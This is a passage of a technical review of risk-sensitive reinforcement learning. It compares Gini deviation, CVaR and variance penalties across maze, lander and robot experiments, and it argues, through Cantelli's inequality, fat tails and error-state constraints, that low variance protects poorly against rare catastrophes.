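The 2025 study contains no convergence proof for its methods. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) proves convergence of a different algorithm for a class of objectives that weight quantiles smoothly, which includes the mean minus λ times the Gini deviation. The algorithm estimates the curvature of the objective as well as its gradient, which lets it escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the policy can still improve. Halving the permitted error takes about 11 times as many runs. The guarantee is only local, and the paper's experiments were designed to find risk-seeking policies, so they do not test a Gini penalty.

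### The maze, the lander and the robots

The 2023 study tested the Gini method against four variance-based methods, with 10 random seeds for each. Three penalized the variance of the total return: plain double sampling, the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues, and the 2018 block coordinate ascent algorithm. The fourth was the volatility method of Zhang and colleagues.

The first task was the maze with the goal bonus. One cell on the shortest path gave a reward of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean reward was −1, the same as for any other move, so a risk-neutral agent would cross the cell, while a cautious one would take a slightly longer path around it. With a reward of 20 at the goal, double sampling and the Gini method learned the safe path well. The block coordinate method took it much less often, and the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues never learned to reach the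 goal.

Luo and colleagues then raised the goal reward to 40. The total-return variance of the safe path was still zero, but double sampling now failed to reach the goal. The volatility method, which had found the safe path before, also failed, because its penalty on the larger reward exceeded the reward itself. The Gini method still learned the safe path.

Double sampling fails because its estimator uses squared returns. The larger bonus raises the safe path's squared return from about 100 to about 900. A baseline or the pairwise formula above would have removed this effect.

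The comparison with two of the other methods was also uneven. The Gini method and double sampling used batches of 50 runs, while the block coordinate method and the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues updated the policy after every run.

In the second task, LunarLander, the agent earns 100 points for landing a spacecraft safely. Landing on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 90. None of the four variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy, though the block coordinate method learned to land but later lost the ability. The volatility method again turned the certain reward for success into a punishment of about −1,900 points at λ = 0.2. The Gini agent earned about as much as an agent without a penalty and landed on the left more often.

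The third set of tests used three simulated robots: an inverted pendulum, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each received noisy rewards, with a standard deviation of 10 per step, in one part of its track. Agents trained with the Gini method earned more reward and spent less time in the noisy region than agents trained with methods based on total-return variance. Agents trained with the volatility method also learned to avoid the noise in all three tasks.

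It did less well when Luo and colleagues made the noise fade with distance, so that HalfCheetah and Swimmer had to move forward to reduce their risk. Only agents trained with the Gini method then clearly tended to move forward. The choice of robots was limited because similar noise kept even agents without a penalty from learning in other MuJoCo tasks.

### Nine measures compared

Luo and colleagues (2025) tested all nine measures on the total return in a similar maze, the lander, the inverted pendulum and HalfCheetah, again with 10 seeds. They used four kinds of noise in the maze's risky cell: normal, uniform, skewed (from a Pareto distribution), and a hand-made mixture with occasional outliers near −56 and 55. CVaR deviation used the worst 20% of returns, and the interquantile range ran from the 10% to the 90% quantile.

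Variance and semivariance gave unstable updates and often failed to produce a useful policy. Agents trained with the other seven measures found the safe path in the maze, some more reliably than others. The standard deviation worked well with normal noise but worse with uniform and Pareto noise. The interquantile range and mean-median deviation worked less well with the uniform noise and the hand-made mixture.

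The differences were clearer in the lander task, where the noise had a standard deviation of 100:

| Measure | Largest safe λ | λ in the maze | λ in the lander | Landings on the safe side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR deviation | 1 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4 | over 80% |
| Gini deviation | 1 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.6 | over 80% |
| Mean absolute deviation | ½ | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | over 80% |
| Semideviation | 1 | 1.2–1.3 | 0.6 | over 80% |
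| Interquantile range | none | 0.3 | 0.4 | fewer than the four above |
| Mean-median deviation | 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6 | under 60% |
| Standard deviation | none | 0.7–1.0 | 0.4 | under 60% |

The first four measures also did well on the pendulum, though the Gini agent took slightly longer to learn to avoid risk. On HalfCheetah, penalizing the interquantile range kept the robot out of the noisy region most, followed by Gini and CVaR deviation. Luo and colleagues consider Gini and CVaR deviation the most consistent overall. Agents trained with any measure except variance or semivariance earned more reward on HalfCheetah than PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty, which suggests that PPO had not finished learning.

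Several of the best settings lie outside the safe range. At λ = 1.4, the Gini score gives negative weight to quantiles above a level of about 0.86, so improving the best 14% of returns lowers the score. The maze results for Gini deviation, semideviation and mean absolute deviation therefore do not show that monotone versions of these penalties would have worked as well.

The λ values tested for variance were much too large. In the lander task, Luo and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 for every measure, although λ has different units for variance. For an agent that always lands on the noisy side, the noise alone has a variance of 10,000. At the chosen λ of 0.4, this gives a penalty of 4,000 points, while a safe landing earns 100. The Gini deviation of the same noise is about 56, so its penalty at λ = 0.6 is about 34. A variance penalty of that size would need a λ of about 0.0034. Squaring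 the returns does make the gradient noisier, but the experiment cannot show how much of the instability came from squaring and how much from the excessive λ.

The tests also provide little evidence about which measure handles risk best. The noisy rewards were in places that the agent could recognize and avoid while losing little reward, so any measure that penalizes noise leads to the same behavior. Most of the noise was symmetric, which hides the difference between measures that count only losses and those that also count gains. None of the noise resembled a rare disaster. In the maze, its standard deviation was between about 14 and 20. Even the Pareto noise had a finite variance, and the hand-made outliers were common enough for a batch of 50 runs through the cell to contain several.

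### Exponential utility as another repair

A designer can also avoid the monotonicity problem without a separate measure of spread. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, maximize a criterion based on exponential utility, which in the notation used here is

−(1/(2λ)) log E[exp(−2λG)].

For small λ this is close to E[G] − λVar(G), but for any λ it rises with every gain. It also has a nonlinear recursion from one state to the next. Exponentials of large returns can overflow or shrink to almost zero, so Granados and Pacheco let the agent learn the logarithm of the exponential value, and they rescale and limit its updates.

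They compared their algorithm with the Gini and volatility methods on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, using 10 seeds and noisy regions like those in the 2023 study. Their algorithm learned to avoid the noise, earned about as much as the other methods, and did better than the volatility method on Ant. The Gini method ran on PPO and the others on TD3, so differences between its results and theirs may come from the learning algorithm rather than the risk measure.

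## Why low variance is weak protection against catastrophe

A variance penalty can lead an agent to risk a disaster it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose policy A returns 100 dollars on average, with everyday noise of variance 4. Policy B has the same mean and noise of variance 1, except that it also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 dollars.

This chance of disaster lowers B's mean by 0.001 dollars and adds 1,000²/1,000,000 = 1 to its variance, the same amount as a coin toss to win or lose one dollar. An agent that maximizes only the mean chooses A. With a variance penalty, A scores 100 − 4λ and B scores about 99.999 − 2λ, so the agent switches to B once λ exceeds 0.0005.

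Variance increases with the size of a loss. At the same odds, a loss of 2,000 dollars would add 4 to B's variance, and A would score higher at any λ. But a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 dollars has the same variance as a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a million. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists this as a limit of variance, which can understate risk by neglecting improbable but very severe events.

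Exponential utility favors A instead, although it nearly agrees with the variance penalty on small risks. At λ = 0.01 and with normal noise, the variance penalty deducts 0.04 from A's score and 0.02 from B's, while the exponential criterion deducts 0.04 from A's and about 309 from B's. That is hardly reasonable if the loss really is 1,000 dollars, since few people would pay 309 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. Choosing B may then be sensible, and it is troubling only if the 1,000 represents something like a death or a destroyed factory.

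### What a low variance does guarantee

The best defense of variance is a theorem that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that the return falls k or more below its mean:

P(G ≤ E[G] − k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²),

where σ² is the variance. To prove it, let D = E[G] − G be the shortfall and pick any c > 0. Whenever D is at least k, (D + c)² is at least (k + c)². The average of (D + c)² is σ² + c², so the probability cannot exceed (σ² + c²)/(k + c)². This expression is smallest at c = σ²/k, where it equals the right-hand side above.

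The upper limit on the probability of a 1,000-dollar shortfall for B is two in a million, only twice the true probability of the disaster. An agent that keeps its variance low therefore does limit the probability of large losses, even if nobody knows what might cause them.

The same inequality gives an upper limit of four in a million on A's probability of a 1,000-dollar shortfall, although A has no disaster. That shortfall is 500 standard deviations, so it will never happen in practice if A's noise is normal. But this conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution. The variance alone can't give a tighter limit, because for any σ and k, some two-outcome distribution reaches Cantelli's limit exactly.

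A limit of two in a million on the probability of disaster is too high for a policy that runs on many machines. A fleet of 10,000 machines that each complete one run a day makes 3.65 million runs a year, so this limit would allow about seven disasters a year. A limit of one in a billion would allow about one every 270 years. To guarantee the one-in-a-billion limit with Cantelli's inequality, the designer would have to reduce the variance to about 0.001, a standard deviation of 3 cents. Everyday noise alone gives both policies far more variance than that.

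### Disasters missing from the data

All of this assumes the designer knows the variance. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate it, and there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 runs of B include a disaster. In the other 99% of cases, the sample variance is close to 1, and B looks a quarter as risky as A. If one disaster occurs, the sample variance jumps to about 101, and B looks about 25 times as risky as A. The estimate is correct on average but almost never close to the true value of 2. Reducing its standard error to 10% of the true variance takes about 25 million runs.

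The effect of a disaster on a TD learner's variance estimate can also fade. Suppose each run of B is a single step and the learner updates the estimate with a constant step size of 0.001. One disaster raises the estimate by about 1,000. If the agent keeps running B, the estimate falls back to 2 after roughly 7,000 ordinary runs, long before the next disaster is likely.

Engineers often clip extreme rewards or updates to stabilize learning, which makes this problem worse. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb makes a similar criticism of statistical methods that discount outliers. A measure that hardly changes after an extreme event may be stable only because it is uninformative. His example is a town that plans its levees from past floods. The town assigns no probability to a flood worse than the worst on record, even though the record flood was itself worse than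 all earlier ones.

The experiments by Tamar, Liu, Zhang, Luo and their colleagues do not show how variance-penalized agents handle catastrophes. Their agents faced noisy rewards, noisy movements or ordinary financial losses, often enough to learn from them. The stock-market study by Huang and colleagues comes closer because its test period included the 2008 crisis. But the portfolios recovered, so the study did not test irreversible loss.

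### Infinite and slowly converging variances

B has one possible disaster of a known size. In other tasks, losses have no typical size, and their variance may be infinite. Many quantities have power-law tails, meaning the probability of a value above x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x. A lower tail exponent α means a fatter tail. With α = 3, for example, a loss above 2x is about one-eighth as likely as a loss above x. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite.

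Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, proposed such a model for cotton prices. He averaged the squared daily price changes over longer and longer periods starting in 1900, and the average did not settle, although his sample was "enormous by economic standards". An exponent of about 1.7 fitted daily changes from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958, and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940. With this exponent, the sample variance typically grows by half each time the amount of data increases tenfold, without limit. A later version of the paper adds that the largest change makes up an appreciable share of the sum of all changes.

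Mandelbrot also objected to analysts' common practice of tracing each extreme price change to a specific cause and excluding it before studying the rest. There may be no clear gap between the extreme changes and the others, so the cutoff may be arbitrary. An engineer who removes crashes from the training data because each had its own explanation makes the same mistake.

Fama (1963) concluded in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis* that if the true variance is infinite, the sample variance is "probably a meaningless measure of dispersion". A variance penalty gives every policy with infinite variance a score of minus infinity, so it cannot distinguish such a policy from one that takes the same risks at half the stakes. Monotone mean-variance utility doesn't solve this, because it caps only the gains. Černý and colleagues still require the losses of every permitted strategy to have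 a finite average square.

Later research on stock prices has mostly found exponents near 3, which would make the variance finite. The variance estimate still converges slowly if α is below 4, because squared deviations then have infinite variance. Halving the estimate's error takes four times as many observations for thin-tailed data, eight times as many for α = 3, and 32 times as many for α = 2.5.

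Taleb goes further and calls variance and standard deviation unusable even when they exist. He compares a normal distribution with one in which 20% of people own 80% of the land. Estimating the mean to the same accuracy takes 30 observations for the normal distribution and 10¹¹ for the other. A plot in his book shows that the Sharpe ratios of hedge funds before 2008 did not predict how well the funds survived the crisis. If anything, a high ratio weakly predicted failure.

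The comparison with land ownership exaggerates the problem for most financial data. The 80/20 distribution has an exponent of about 1.16, so its variance is infinite and even its mean is hard to estimate. With an exponent of 3, the variance can be estimated, but only with a lot of data.

Theorems in reinforcement learning usually assume that variance is finite. Tamar and colleagues, for example, require every policy to have a bounded mean and variance. This requirement is easy to meet if rewards and run lengths are limited. But if an agent reaches one of those limits only once in a million runs, a sample of 10,000 runs will probably not include such a run, and the variance estimated from that sample will not reflect it.

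### What makes variance tolerable in finance

Investors have used variance for decades despite these problems. But irreversible harm undermines four conditions that investors can typically rely on: they make many bets, can recover from most losses, have plenty of data and measure everything in money.

When an investor makes 100 independent bets of equal size, much of the luck cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average gain is a tenth of that of a single bet. But if a disaster can happen only once, repetition makes it more likely. A million runs of B have a 63% chance of leading to disaster. The variance penalty does not reflect this if the designer applies it to one run at a time. Nor does it if the designer treats the runs as independent and adds them up, because the mean and the variance both grow a millionfold and the ranking stays the same.

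The designer can correct this by modeling the disaster as the end of the process. Suppose the designer plans a million runs, each earning about 100 dollars, but a disaster stops all further runs. Policy A then earns 100 million dollars with a standard deviation of 2,000. Policy B earns about 63 million on average, with a standard deviation of about 36 million. A variance penalty now ranks A far above B, but so does the mean alone, so the improvement comes from the better model rather than the penalty.

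Many reinforcement learning methods assume that losses are recoverable. García and Fernández point out that these methods often require an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, but a helicopter cannot take off again after a crash. They describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that permits only policies that leave the agent able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability. Even in finance, losses are not always recoverable. According to Taleb, large American banks lost more money in 1982 than they had earned in their entire history.

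Financial data are plentiful, but even a long record of cotton prices was not enough to estimate their variance reliably. A factory that has never exploded has no data on explosions. Its operators may have records of leaks or high pressure, but to estimate the risk of an explosion, they need a model of how these lead to one. Taleb recommends a statistical version of this approach, which estimates the tail exponent from the available data and uses it to extrapolate to larger events. This extrapolation is reliable only if the same power law holds beyond the data.

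### Putting a number on a disaster

The remaining condition, a natural scale in money, is the hardest to meet. If rewards are bounded, the variance is always finite, but its size depends on the number the designer assigns to the disaster. At λ = 0.01, the agent chooses B if the disaster counts as a loss of 1,000 and A if it counts as 2,000, with the switch at about 1,680. If the loss stands for a human life, no measurement can show whether the correct number is above or below 1,680.

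Assigning the disaster a very large loss does not solve the problem. If the loss is one million, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster adds as much to the variance as all of B's everyday noise. The agent's choice then depends on differences in probability that nobody can measure, and ordinary noise hardly matters. A single disaster during training would also produce an enormous update.

Climate economists have had a similar dispute. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that limited data leave a fat tail of possible climate damage. Under standard assumptions about utility, society should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst future. Setting a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be makes this amount finite, but the amount then depends heavily on the limit. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions,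 including a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck made a related objection and added that thin-tailed risks can also justify strong climate policy. The dispute is about expected utility, not variance, but both calculations require someone to decide how bad the worst case is.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to assigning a catastrophe a numerical value in the return. In their example of a chemical plant, the return represents the plant's output, and they consider it inappropriate for the same number to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people.

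### Limiting the probability of an error state

Their alternative, first published in 2005, leaves the disaster out of the reward. The designer marks certain states as error states and chooses a limit on the probability of reaching one. The agent maximizes its mean return subject to this limit.

Let q(s) be the probability that a run from state s reaches an error state. It is 1 in an error state and 0 wherever a run has ended safely. In every other state,

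q(s) = E[q(S′)],

where S′ is the next state. This is an ordinary Bellman equation. Since q is the mean of a cost that is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, it contains no squared mean, and the agent can estimate it by TD learning.

The learning algorithm maximizes ξE[G] − q. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the lowest-risk policy, and raises ξ in steps, relearning the policy each time, until the risk exceeds the limit. Without discounting, a fixed ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable probability of entering an error state, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that achieves it. This search is a heuristic, and it considers only deterministic policies, while the best policy under such a limit may have to randomize.

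Geibel and Wysotzki give an example in which variance fails to reveal this kind of risk. In a small grid with error states along two edges, the agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal. Almost all runs of a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible returned zero, so its variance was no higher than that of a policy that headed for the goals. They conclude that "a policy with a small variance can therefore have a large risk".

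Their main test is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow varies randomly, and the agent sets the outflow at each of 16 steps. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared difference from 0.8. The tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of zero in every run. This is the highest possible mean with no variance, so the policy is optimal for every λ. With the inflows used in the study, the tank level would go outside its limits in more than 40% of runs under this policy.

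On the tank, Geibel and Wysotzki tested an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that gives more weight to unexpectedly bad steps, not a variance-penalized agent. Changing the algorithm's risk parameter made no difference. Geibel and Wysotzki's conclusion that variance methods are unsuitable rests on the argument above, which needs no experiment. But the example is one-sided, because the reward contains no information about the tank's level. If a violation lowered the reward, a variance penalty would respond to it, though the designer would again have to choose the size of the loss.

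With a 10% limit on the probability of a violation, the error-state algorithm achieved an average total squared difference of 0.020 on this task, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Much of this improvement came from observing the tank's level. When the learning agent had to fix its actions in advance, as the analytical method did, the total was 0.062.

A limit of 10% is far above the probabilities that matter in a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the probability of an error is below one in a million, the designer needs about three million runs without one. García and Fernández also note that an agent that learns the risk by TD methods has to visit error states repeatedly, which could mean crashing many helicopters or bankrupting many companies.

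### Severity and safety constraints

An error-state probability does not depend on how serious the error is, so a small overflow counts the same as an explosion. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) make this point in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* about chance constraints in general, which limit the probability that a cost exceeds some threshold. They consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not when costs above the threshold can vary.

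To find a better measure, they imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. They propose six axioms for the size of the deposit:

- A robot whose costs are never lower needs at least as large a deposit.
- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the deposit by that number.
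- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
- Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

The mean plus a multiple of the variance satisfies the second and last of these and violates the other four. Majumdar and Pavone write that it satisfies only the last, but the second also holds, because a fixed cost raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.

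The measures that satisfy all six axioms are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, and Majumdar and Pavone recommend choosing among them. But the axioms do not prevent the reversal. If the noise in A and B is normal, the average of the worst 5% of returns is 95.87 dollars for A and 97.92 for B, so CVaR at this level also ranks B higher. CVaR ranks A higher only when it averages roughly the worst one in 4,000 runs or fewer. The ordinary mean also satisfies all six axioms, and it ranks A higher. The framework also takes all costs to be in money, so it does not specify how much an irreversible harm should count.

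Recent work applies tail measures to safety constraints. A typical constraint limits the average of some cost, such as how often a robot hits a wall. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that an average can hide catastrophic events in the tail. They replace the averages in both the objective and the constraints with measures such as CVaR. For the worst fraction β of rewards, the modified reward is

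t − max(0, t − R)/β,

where t is an additional variable that the algorithm adjusts. As with the target variable for variance, holding t fixed makes this an ordinary reward, so existing learning algorithms such as PPO can maximize it.

Lee and colleagues apply the measure to single-step rewards rather than the total return. This helps an agent avoid harmful steps that recur, but a disaster that takes up one step in a million has little influence unless β is very small, and then only a tiny fraction of the data affects the penalty. The theory also assumes bounded rewards, so the designer still has to decide how low the reward for a disaster should be.

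Planning for the worst possible case doesn't require choosing a probability, but it can make an agent too cautious to act. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car designed only to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. García and Fernández report that a worst-case version of Q-learning was so pessimistic in a simulated cliff world that it could do more harm than good.

García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every dangerous state without outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to enter a dangerous state before it can recognize the danger. Designers can supply this knowledge through demonstrations or a teacher who advises the agent while it learns. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used an evolutionary method, which improves a population of candidate policies by selection. The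 starting population included neural networks that imitated teachers who flew without errors.
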